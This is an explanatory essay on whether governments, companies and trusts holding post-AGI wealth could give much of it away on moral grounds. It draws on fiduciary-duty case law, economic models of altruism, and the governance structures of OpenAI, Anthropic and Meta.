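# Whether states and corporations holding post-AGI resources can act on moral conclusions

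## Why an institution may not do what its leaders believe is right

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. If it makes the world enormously richer, much of the new wealth may belong to governments, companies and public funds rather than directly to individuals. Even if the leaders of these institutions accepted a conclusion about what a very rich civilisation ought to do with its resources, the institutions might not be able to act on it.

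The answer in any given case would be a moral conclusion: a judgement about what ought to be done, reached by reasoning, that may conflict with the institution's interest or with its mandate. A mandate is the set of purposes for which an institution or official may use resources. Suppose that in the post-AGI period (the years after such AI exists) one company owns a good part of the world's automated factories and is worth $100 trillion. Its chief executive spends a year thinking about ethics with the help of very capable AI advisers, and comes to believe that most of this wealth should go to curing disease in countries where the company has no customers and expects none. Suppose too that the chief executive is sincere, and right. Several things still have to happen before the money does any good:

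1. The leader accepts the conclusion and cares enough to act on it.
2. The leader has the authority to spend the institution's wealth that way.
3. The leader stays in office long enough to see it through.
4. The institution can bear the cost against rivals that give nothing away.
5. Subordinates carry out the decision roughly as the leader meant it.

A single failed step stops the action. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, the company would act about a third of the time. In practice the steps are not independent. A chief executive who expects dismissal may never raise the idea, and a board may avoid appointing anyone likely to raise it. A leader's discretion is the range of choices they can make before a board overrules them, voters or shareholders remove them, or a competitor overtakes them. Authority, tenure and rivals together determine how wide that range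 is.

For a company, the obvious difficulty is authority. The chief executive does not own the $100 trillion, and directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the party whose affairs they manage. A head of government might have wider legal powers but would face an older objection, reason of state (*raison d'état*), the doctrine that a state's security and interests may override ordinary moral rules.

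Economists and political scientists describe much of this in terms of principals and agents. An agent makes or carries out decisions on behalf of a principal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), which applies the framework to AI, argues that delegation between people causes problems because the two sides "already possess distinct and sometimes competing values". Agency loss is the gap between what a principal wants and what its agents do.

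A chief executive is both the shareholders' agent and the staff's principal. In the $100 trillion case, the chief executive suffers an agency loss if the staff quietly water down the donation, but the shareholders suffer a very large one if the staff carry it out exactly as instructed. Audits, board approvals and spending limits, which exist to stop executives using other people's money for their own ends, obstruct donations about as much as theft.

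Leaders' good values are not the main reason institutions behave well today. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence, argues that states serve human needs largely because they depend on human participation and support. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus.

### Whether the leaders would be convinced

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine the first step at length in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the achievable value, so a civilisation is unlikely to reach one unless somebody aims at it. Their most hopeful scenario is widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, in which most people with power come to hold the right view of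 what makes the future good and are significantly motivated to pursue it.

The motivation in question is demanding, because a president must want to do whatever is best and must change course when the answer changes. Wanting to build hospitals does not qualify if the president would keep building them after learning that something else did far more good.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought such convergence was likely enough that even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. On this view, the dictator would work out what is valuable, come to want it, and mostly succeed in achieving it. Nearly all the doubts in the essay are about the first two steps.

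People today agree that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable, but these are useful for almost any goal, and the agreement may not last once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly. Some of the agreement also comes from conformity. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also reflected very little so far, so their views could be close now even if further reflection would drive them far apart.

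AI advisers would help correct errors of fact and logic, but they might not help a leader who does not want to hear the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that politicians already choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, the correct view may well be so strange that people who learn it have little motivation to act on it, or that people avoid learning it. If there are no such truths, people who start from different views have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two convinced utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and so about how to use nearly all resources. Leaders like the chief executive in the example above are therefore likely to be rare.

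The essay also considers "blockers", which are things that could go wrong even if good motives were widely shared. One is extinction, and another is that the future results from something like evolution, without anyone choosing it. Among institutions, this would be competitive selection, in which those that grow or survive better come to hold a larger share of resources, whatever anyone intends. False beliefs about non-moral matters might also spread better than true ones, or early decisions might lock later generations out of the best outcomes.

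MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise, where a minority with the right values bargains with everyone else, perhaps taking distant galaxies and leaving the nearer ones to people who care more about them. But compromise could also fail. If only a few people hold power, none of them may hold the right view, and under majority rule the majority might ban things that a minority values very highly. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a short summary of the essay, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given survival, at something like 5–10% of what it could be.

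### The argument from diminishing returns

People might become more willing to use their money to do good as they get richer. Most people want things for themselves and also have some wish, perhaps a weak one, to do good. Spending on themselves has diminishing returns. A tenth house, for example, adds much less than the first. The good that money can do for others falls off more slowly, because there is usually someone else to help. So at some level of wealth, people should value giving away the next dollar more than spending it on themselves.

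Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, expresses this as a utility function of the form f(x) + y, where x is what a person spends on themselves, with diminishing returns, and y is what they spend altruistically, with constant returns. A numerical version, which is not the authors' own, makes the effect easy to see. Let a person with wealth W consume c, give away the rest, and choose c to maximise

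ln(c) + a(W − c)

where a is the value the person puts on each dollar given away. One more dollar of consumption adds 1/c and costs a, so the two balance when c = 1/a. If a is one billionth per dollar, the person consumes $1 billion. Someone with less than that gives nothing. Someone with $10 billion gives away 90%, and someone with $1 trillion gives away $999 billion, or 99.9%. Making the person ten times less altruistic raises consumption to $10 billion, which still leaves 99% of the trillion for other people. With a large enough fortune, the strength of the altruism hardly matters.

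MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with the argument that very rich people will spend most of their resources on whichever preference satiates most slowly, but they see no guarantee that this preference will be a moral one. Somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want bigger art installations than a rival has. People can also spend without limit on an ideology.

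Billionaires' giving so far is not encouraging. They hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that they give around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. They add in a note to the collected series that billionaires probably reinvest most of what they earn, so philanthropy may be 20–50% of what they spend. This makes the 6% hard to interpret, because the figures don't distinguish billionaires who are saving to give later from those who will never give.

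A follow-up, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), shows that a second limitless preference can completely undo the argument. In its model, people care about ordinary consumption, which has diminishing returns, and about two things that don't: running simulations of themselves and, five billion times more weakly, a shared good such as new civilisations of flourishing people. A person who owned all of the world's $100 trillion would spend $400 on ordinary consumption, the rest on simulations, and nothing on the shared good. The numbers are artificial, but whenever two preferences both have constant returns, every spare dollar goes to the stronger one, however much wealth there is.

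### Why a mandate is different from an appetite

Individuals' preferences are uncertain, but an optimist can hope that most of them satiate. An institution's mandate may have no such limit. If a fund's managers must maximise its returns, another dollar of return always counts. In the formula above, something like mk would replace ln(c), where k is the capital the fund keeps and m is a constant. The best choice is then to keep everything if m is larger than a, and to give everything away if m is smaller, however rich the fund is. For managers who stick to a mandate that does not include the moral end, a is zero.

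John Maynard Keynes came close to this point in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which predicted that economic growth would largely solve the problem of subsistence within a century. Keynes thought it would remain reasonable to be "economically purposive for others" after it had stopped being reasonable for oneself. He was thinking hopefully of duties to neighbours who were still poor. The idea applies equally to trustees and company directors, but with a less hopeful implication, because they may still have a duty to make other people richer after losing all interest in getting richer themselves.

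Shareholders or citizens who had all they wanted could rewrite an institution's mandate, but wealth shared among many people may leave each of them far short of that point. A $1 trillion fund held for ten million citizens comes to $100,000 each, while the person in the formula starts to give only at $1 billion. A single owner of the fund would therefore give away nearly all of it, but the citizens, acting separately, would give nothing.

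An institution can in principle be more generous than its members would be individually. In Forethought's model, ten billion people who divide $100 trillion equally and do not coordinate spend nothing on the shared good. If they can all agree to pay for it, they spend $99 trillion, because everyone else then matches each person's contribution. Historically, large groups have secured such agreement through taxation. This generosity may not extend beyond national borders, though, because someone who values national benefit a hundred times as much as benefit to the world does better to make the agreement with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

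How much growing wealth helps depends on what is stopping the institution. Sometimes the problem is absolute cost, as when a vaccination programme costs $50 billion and the treasury has $40 billion to spare. Growth removes such constraints, and AGI might remove many of them.

Constraints of relative position are harder to escape. Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from relative needs, which they feel only because they want to be above others. He suspected that relative needs might be insatiable. States have a similar need in security competition, where they struggle for relative power because no higher authority guarantees their safety. If two states have equal resources and one gives away a fraction g while the other gives nothing, the generous state holds (1 − g)/(2 − g) of their remaining combined resources. If it gives away half, it holds a third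 of the total. If it gives away 99.9%, like the trillionaire, it holds about a thousandth. These shares don't depend on the size of the two economies, so the gift would be no safer if both became a million times richer.

By the same formula, giving away only 1% still leaves the generous state with 49.7% of the total, and 1% of $100 trillion is $1 trillion. Growth can therefore make a moral obligation to give a fixed sum affordable even under rivalry, but it does not help if the obligation is to give most of what the institution has.

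States today give away only a small share of their income. According to the OECD (2026), the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in development aid in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income. If their incomes grew a thousandfold and the share held steady, aid would come to about $174 trillion a year, which could help enormously but would still be a tiny part of what they had. There is little reason to expect the share to hold steady. It was 0.34% in 2024, and the 23.1% fall in aid in real terms the following year was the largest on record. Aid also serves diplomatic and commercial aims, so it is only a rough guide to what governments do from moral conviction.

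The remaining constraints are limits on authority, meaning who may decide and for what purposes. A trustee who may not give away $1,000 of a beneficiary's money still may not do so when the fund reaches $1 billion. Wealth might loosen such rules indirectly by making voters or shareholders more relaxed about them, or tighten them because a bigger fund attracts more claimants and closer scrutiny. Some of the rules are commitment devices, which make it difficult or impossible to change course later, and they were set up partly to restrain leaders with sudden convictions. A charter loose enough to permit the $100 trillion donation would also let the next chief executive act on entirely different beliefs.

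## What company and trust law lets directors and trustees give away

The fiduciary duty of company directors has two parts. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. Whether these duties would stop the $100 trillion company from curing disease abroad depends partly on how closely a court would examine the board's decision, and courts usually don't examine such decisions very closely.

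In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, judges distinguish the standard of conduct, which is what directors should do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when somebody sues them. Vice Chancellor Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, described the standard of conduct as an obligation to seek the greatest long-term value for the company's shareholders. The usual standard of review, the business judgement rule, is much easier to meet. As the Delaware courts explained in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were helping the company, and upholds the decision if any rational business purpose could explain it. A shareholder can defeat the presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest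 in it. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair.

A board may not even need to supply the business purpose itself. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (Illinois, 1968), a minority shareholder of the Chicago Cubs complained that the team was losing money because it had no floodlights. Every other major league baseball team played night games at home. Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the club, allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The judges dismissed the case, suggesting that a worse neighbourhood might keep spectators away or reduce the stadium's value. They did not ask whether Wrigley had reasoned that way, because the shareholder had alleged no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest.

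### Companies that tried to be generous

In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that directors may choose how to pursue profit for the shareholders but may not replace that goal with another. Ford Motor had made about $60 million in the year to July 1916 and held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, announced an end to special dividends and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, giving up at least $48 million a year. He said he wanted to spread the benefits of the business to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10%, sued. The court gathered from Ford's testimony that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public.

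Ford still got most of what he wanted. The court upheld an order to pay a dividend, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Payment of Dividends* (2016) puts at $19.3 million. But it left the price cut alone and lifted a ban on building the new plant, reasoning that judges are "not business experts". Lawyers still quote the court's statement that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", though Rhee (2023) calls it gratuitous. Ford may also have been less altruistic than he sounded. The legal scholar Mark Roe argues that high wages helped Ford keep out union organisers and protect a very profitable monopoly, and that saying so in court would have hurt the company's reputation with workers and car buyers.

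Courts have treated outright gifts more favourably than Ford's philosophy. Delaware's corporation statute lets companies donate to charity and sets no limit on the amount. In *Theodora Holding v. Henderson* (1969), the controlling shareholder of a family company had it give about $528,000 of stock to a foundation to pay for a camp for underprivileged boys. His ex-wife's holding company sued, but the court upheld the gift. Quimbee's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* gives the company's total income that year as $19.1 million, so the gift was 2.8% of it. According to LexPlug's *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson*, the amount must be reasonable and the charity legitimate, and the limits on tax deductions are a helpful guide to what is reasonable.

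Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this test in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), which concerned a museum that Occidental Petroleum wanted to build for the art collection of its chairman, Armand Hammer. The commitments included about $50 million for construction and an annuity costing $24 million after tax, according to PastPaperHero's *Sullivan v. Hammer*. The judges were reviewing a settlement, so they did not have to rule on the gift itself. A committee of outside directors had approved the plan, and the judges thought shareholders would probably lose at trial. The lower court had approved the settlement despite "a good deal of skepticism" about a claim that putting Occidental's name on the building was worth $10 million to the company.

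Craigslist, the classified-advertising website, fared worse in the Delaware courts. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, charged for very few advertisements and wanted this to continue after their deaths. eBay had bought 28.4% of the company. The two men adopted a rights plan, which would dilute the holding of anyone who bought too many shares, and defended it as a way to protect a culture of public service. Chancellor William Chandler said he admired the aim, but the men had chosen to form a for-profit company, had accepted millions of dollars from an outside investor, and made no serious attempt to show that the culture earned anything for shareholders. He cancelled the rights plan and, as Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* records, a share issue too. He did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and he accepted that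 the two men could keep its culture while they controlled the company.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that fiduciary duty gives companies a reason not to raise their profits by damaging the rest of the economy, because most investors own shares in many companies and lose out when one does this. He alleged that Meta had done so by putting its users' engagement ahead of their safety. Laster dismissed the claim because directors owe their duties to people as investors in that particular company, and need not consider what the same people gain or lose as owners of other shares, as employees or as customers. He thought that governments should deal with such harms by regulation, which directors must obey even when breaking the law would be profitable. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a reply on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, stresses that boards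 with no duty to consider these harms may still choose to.

The position in the UK is similar. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, a director must act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders. In doing so, the director must consider employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment, but these groups cannot sue if the director gives them little weight. In 2023 the environmental charity ClientEarth, which had bought a few shares in Shell, tried to sue its directors over their climate strategy. The High Court refused permission, largely because weighing such considerations is the directors' job.

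### Giving away $10 billion, then $500 billion

Suppose that a Delaware company with millions of shareholders makes $1 trillion a year, and the board wants to give 1% of it, or $10 billion, to disease control in countries where the company does no business. The statute allows this. The gift is a smaller share of income than the one in *Theodora*, and it is too small to earn a tax deduction, because since 2026 companies have been able to deduct only giving above 1% and up to 10% of taxable income. The business judgement rule protects the directors if they have nothing personal to gain, take advice and can point to a plausible business reason, such as goodwill among governments and recruits. Few charitable gifts have been as large as $10 billion, but courts compare a gift with the company's means.

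A gift of 50% would be five times the deduction ceiling and about 18 times the proportion in *Theodora*. A shareholder could argue that it was unreasonable, and a judge would have trouble seeing why the company needed to buy $500 billion of goodwill every year. The shareholder could also allege bad faith if the directors' emails showed that they simply wanted to cure disease. Many companies have charter clauses that excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but as Laster points out, these do not cover directors who knowingly pursue the wrong objective. A candid, well-meaning director can therefore be in more legal danger than a careless one. No court has decided where between 1% and 50% the limit for this board lies.

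The board could part with the $500 billion more safely by cutting prices or raising wages, which judges treat as ordinary business decisions. Ford's customers, for example, kept their $80 discount. But these measures would only help the company's customers and workers, and the patients in this example are neither.

A shareholder with 60% of the votes and 60% of the shares could replace a reluctant board, but that would not make the gift lawful, because controlling shareholders owe duties to the minority, whose share of the $500 billion is $200 billion. The controller could more easily have the company pay out the $500 billion as a dividend, then give away their own $300 billion, less tax. This is much less useful to a controller who has most of the votes but little of the equity. Mark Zuckerberg controlled a majority of Meta's votes with 13.6% of its equity when McRitchie sued, and a stake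 of that size would receive $68 billion of the dividend.

If every shareholder agreed to the gift, very little would stop it, as long as the company could still pay its creditors. Chandler remarked in the craigslist case that nobody could have objected if the two men had been the only shareholders affected. A company with millions of shareholders will never get unanimous agreement.

### Changing the company's purpose

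Shareholders can change the charter by majority vote, even if they will never be unanimous. Laster drafted sample clauses for companies that wanted to adopt McRitchie's theory. A more common choice is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names one or more benefits to the public. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies both take this form.

In Delaware, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute does not set the weight of each. Informed and disinterested directors meet their duty as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve of the balance they struck. If the company with $1 trillion in annual profits took this form, its board would no longer have to claim that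 every gift was good for business, and it could probably give away 5% or 10% of profits safely. It is less clear whether the board could give away half, because courts have decided very little about the balancing test and an investor could argue that a board giving away $500 billion a year had stopped balancing.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so patients whom the charter promises to help cannot. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The directors must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the statute does not require them to give away any particular amount or to have an outsider certify their work. A majority of shareholders can later vote to turn the company back into an ordinary one.

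### Why trustees have less room

A trustee holds property for particular people or purposes, and usually cannot justify generosity by saying it builds goodwill or helps recruitment. The leading English case is *Cowan v. Scargill* (1985). Half the trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme came from the miners' union, and they refused to approve an investment plan unless it ruled out investments overseas and in industries that competed with coal. The judge, Robert Megarry, held that they had breached their duty. He said that the beneficiaries' best interests normally meant their best financial interests, and that trustees had to put aside their own moral and political views. He allowed for a rare exception where the beneficiaries were all adults with strict moral views, for instance against alcohol, and might not regard extra money from investing in it as a benefit.

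Trustees have more freedom when the trust has a moral purpose. In *Butler-Sloss v. Charity Commission* (2022), the trustees of two charities with environmental aims wanted to invest in line with the Paris climate agreement, which meant excluding many companies and perhaps earning less. The High Court approved the policy, holding that trustees may exclude investments they reasonably think conflict with the charity's purposes, once they have weighed the conflict against the likely financial cost. The judge told trustees to be careful about making decisions on purely moral grounds, because a charity's supporters may disagree with one another. Norway's wealth fund likewise takes its ethical rules from the state that owns it, not from its managers' own moral views.

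American pension law is stricter. In *Spence v. American Airlines* (2025), a pilot sued over the airline's retirement plan because BlackRock, which managed some of the money, had pursued environmental and social aims when voting the plan's shares. Judge Reed O'Connor, in Texas, found that the airline had breached its duty of loyalty by letting these aims and its own business ties with BlackRock influence the plan. He also found that it had not been careless, because it had followed normal industry practice. Later that year he awarded no damages, because the pilot had proved no loss, but ordered the airline to keep non-financial aims out of the plan's voting.

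These disputes were all about which shares to hold and how to vote them. Nobody proposed giving the money away, and a pension trustee who donated 1% of the fund to strangers would have almost no legal defence.

### Whether to leave morality to the shareholders

The economist Milton Friedman thought executives should have little freedom to give away company money. In a 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*, he argued that an executive who spends the company's money on a social cause is spending other people's money. It comes from shareholders if profits fall, customers if prices rise and employees if wages fall. The executive in effect taxes these people and decides how to use the proceeds, without being elected to do either. Shareholders who want to support a cause can use their dividends. Friedman did expect companies to obey the law and follow ethical custom while making their profits.

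Friedman's argument is strong for the $10 billion gift, because medicine that shareholders buy with their dividends cures as many people as medicine that the company buys. But Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales pointed out in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that companies can sometimes do things their shareholders cannot. Say a factory saves $1 million by dumping waste into a river, and cleaning the river costs $3 million. Shareholders who care about the river would be better off if the factory stopped dumping than if they received the $1 million and tried to repair the damage themselves. Hart and Zingales conclude that companies should pursue what their shareholders want overall, including their moral aims, and that shareholders should vote on such questions.

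This supports a company that wants to stop doing harm more than one that wants to give money away. But a vote can also help with gifts, because it binds everyone, as a tax does. If shareholders approve the $10 billion gift, someone who owns a millionth of the company gives up $10,000 and the cause gets $10 billion, rather than the $10,000 it would get if that person gave alone. Friedman's complaint applies again, though, because shareholders who voted against the gift would also have to pay for it. Laster quotes a further objection, that people who cannot agree on solutions to social problems as citizens have little reason to do better as shareholders.

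Institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in 2023, and many such institutions manage other people's savings under fiduciary duties. The company's directors can say that charity is up to the shareholders, but a shareholder may be a pension fund whose trustees can say that the law allows them to consider only returns. Nobody asks the pensioners, who might be glad to give but own only a tiny part of each company through several layers of managers.

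### How much of this is an excuse

Trustees who say that the law prevents them from giving are mostly telling the truth, but company directors who say so often are not. Giving USA, an annual estimate of American philanthropy, has for years put corporate giving at around 1% of pre-tax profits, far below the 10% that companies can deduct. Boards may have other reasons to hold back, including pressure from investors, but they have no good reason to fear losing a lawsuit over a somewhat larger gift.

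In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton bought back retired executives' shares for $162.46 each shortly before a sale that would have paid about $700 a share. This left another $60 million for the remaining shareholders. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the board owed the retirees no duty to refrain from the buyback. Laster explains that the board could also have let them keep the shares if it believed that employees who saw the firm treat its retirees well would work harder and stay longer. The business judgement rule would have protected either choice, so the law did not require the buyback.

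Having to give a business reason for a gift starts to constrain a company when the gift is so large that nobody can believe the reason. The chief executive of the $100 trillion company wants to give away most of its wealth, so it would reach that limit very quickly.

Legislatures can change the limit on what directors may give away. Open Casebook's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* recounts that, until after the Second World War, it was unclear whether American companies could give to charity without express permission in their charters, and that states settled the matter by amending their corporation statutes. A state can permit giving fairly easily, because no company has to use the permission. Requiring it is much harder for a single state because, as Laster says of Delaware, companies that disliked a demanding rule could incorporate elsewhere.

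## How AI companies have tried to make room for aims other than profit

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies most likely to hold a large share of post-AGI wealth. Each has given a body with a public purpose the power to choose most or all of its directors. Anthropic explained its arrangement by arguing that public benefit corporation law lets directors weigh the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to anyone for doing so. By contrast, Meta has no such body, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its shareholder votes.

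### OpenAI's non-profit and the events of 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investment. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above the investors' caps would go to the non-profit. OpenAI told them it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

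In theory, this nearly solved the problem of the $100 trillion company. If investors had put in $50 billion, with returns capped at an average of 20 times their investment, they would have received at most $1 trillion, leaving $99 trillion for a charity.

OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to make money from a planned sale of employees' shares. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back within four days and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to fire Altman, but if the employees had left, it would have been in charge of a company with hardly any staff.

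This is only partial evidence about boards that act on moral conclusions. An independent review found that the directors acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about AI safety. The directors also explained themselves very badly, and a board with a clear moral case might have kept more of its staff. But a board that gave away most of the company's surplus would be taking money from every employee who owned shares, which is a stronger reason to leave than the dismissal of a popular boss.

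### The 2025 recapitalisation and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit parent give up control of the business in return for shares. It dropped this plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation and abolished the caps on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director.

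The attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions. Under California's memorandum with OpenAI, a safety committee inside the foundation can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. Delaware's conditions require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. OpenAI's directors therefore have more freedom to refuse profits for the sake of safety than to give profits away. They could withhold a dangerous model under this rule, but they would have to balance paying for vaccines against shareholders' interests in the usual way.

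The foundation can spend its own money much more freely because it has no shareholders. If the company paid out $1 trillion a year in dividends, the foundation would receive $260 billion, which is more than all the aid the main donor countries gave in 2025. Under the original caps, it could have received several times as much.

Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that these terms protect the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot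 vote.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The case therefore did not settle whether turning a charity's project into a very valuable business had wronged its donors. Donors usually have little power to enforce a charity's purpose, so enforcement falls mostly to the two attorneys general, who are elected politicians with many other duties.

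### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has places for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial stake in the company. It holds a single share, which carries no right to profits but allows it to elect four of the seven directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the trust at first chose one of five directors, and was to choose more as time passed or the company raised money. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation, and another trustee, Ben Bernanke, used to head the US Federal Reserve.

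The seven founders own another special share through a jointly held company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator in October before the company sold shares to the public, this share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The founders keep that percentage however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders if the founders can't reach a majority. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

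The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks, because its control over one of the four is limited. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, a committee of the board can withhold approval and put the change to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on the committee. If the employees kept a director whom the trust wanted to remove, that director and the founders' three would form a majority. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

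The trust's share has no expiry date, but when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) looked for this override in the charter just before the company went public, and did not find it. The charter let the trust's share become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholder agreed. loops supposed that any override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, and urged the company to release it.

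### What Anthropic told its investors

In the filing, Anthropic warned buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. It called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", in a passage that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes. It also stated on the first page that its directors have a public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests. It gave its public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

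These warnings could matter in court, because Anthropic, unlike craigslist, did not take investors' money as an ordinary for-profit company. But accepting that they will lose every vote does not mean investors have agreed to let the directors give away their profits. Mowshowitz thought that the filing played down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, and that the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

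Public benefit status can change how directors respond to a takeover bid. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis said that Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Musk's very high offer in 2022, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that worry against the price. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist interviewed for the same article, said the real test would come when pursuing the public benefit became costly.

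### The main objections

Both companies have made their leaders hard to remove. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and can renew their one-year terms indefinitely. The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that selecting five people for such a role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

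Critics of such boards often cite the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, which had a largely independent board after Unilever bought it. In 2021 the board decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. The law professor Jesse Fried complained to Fortune (2026) that the directors could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever. He had thought nobody would copy the arrangement, but OpenAI did. Fried describes the danger fairly, but a board that investors could dismiss for costing them money would be of little use for acting on moral conclusions.

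A more serious worry is that the trust may do very little. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, so they act mainly by choosing directors. Frazier could not find an explicit rule that the board has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Outsiders also have few ways to tell whether the trustees are doing their job well. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered doubts about the mission by saying that an obsession with safety and public benefit had been in the company's DNA from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). That statement gives shareholders little to rely on if his successors are less committed to the mission.

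### Whether any of them could give away half

Suppose each company's chief executive proposed the gift to disease control described earlier, $500 billion out of $1 trillion in annual profits, and most investors opposed it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | The foundation elects all of them | The trust elects four and the founders three | Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each |
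| What directors must pursue | A balance of interests, but only the mission on safety and security | A balance of interests | Long-term value for shareholders |
| Who could stop the gift | The foundation, or a shareholder who sues | The trust, through its four directors, or a shareholder who sues | Zuckerberg, or a shareholder who sues with a much stronger case |

Outside investors could not vote down the gift at any of the three companies, so they would have to go to court. At Meta they would probably win, unless Zuckerberg could present the spending as business, which he has a lot of freedom to do. A founder in his position can make a huge, unpopular business investment far more safely than a gift to hospitals. Meta has lost more than $70 billion since 2020 on virtual reality and related products, and the many shareholders who disliked this could not stop him.

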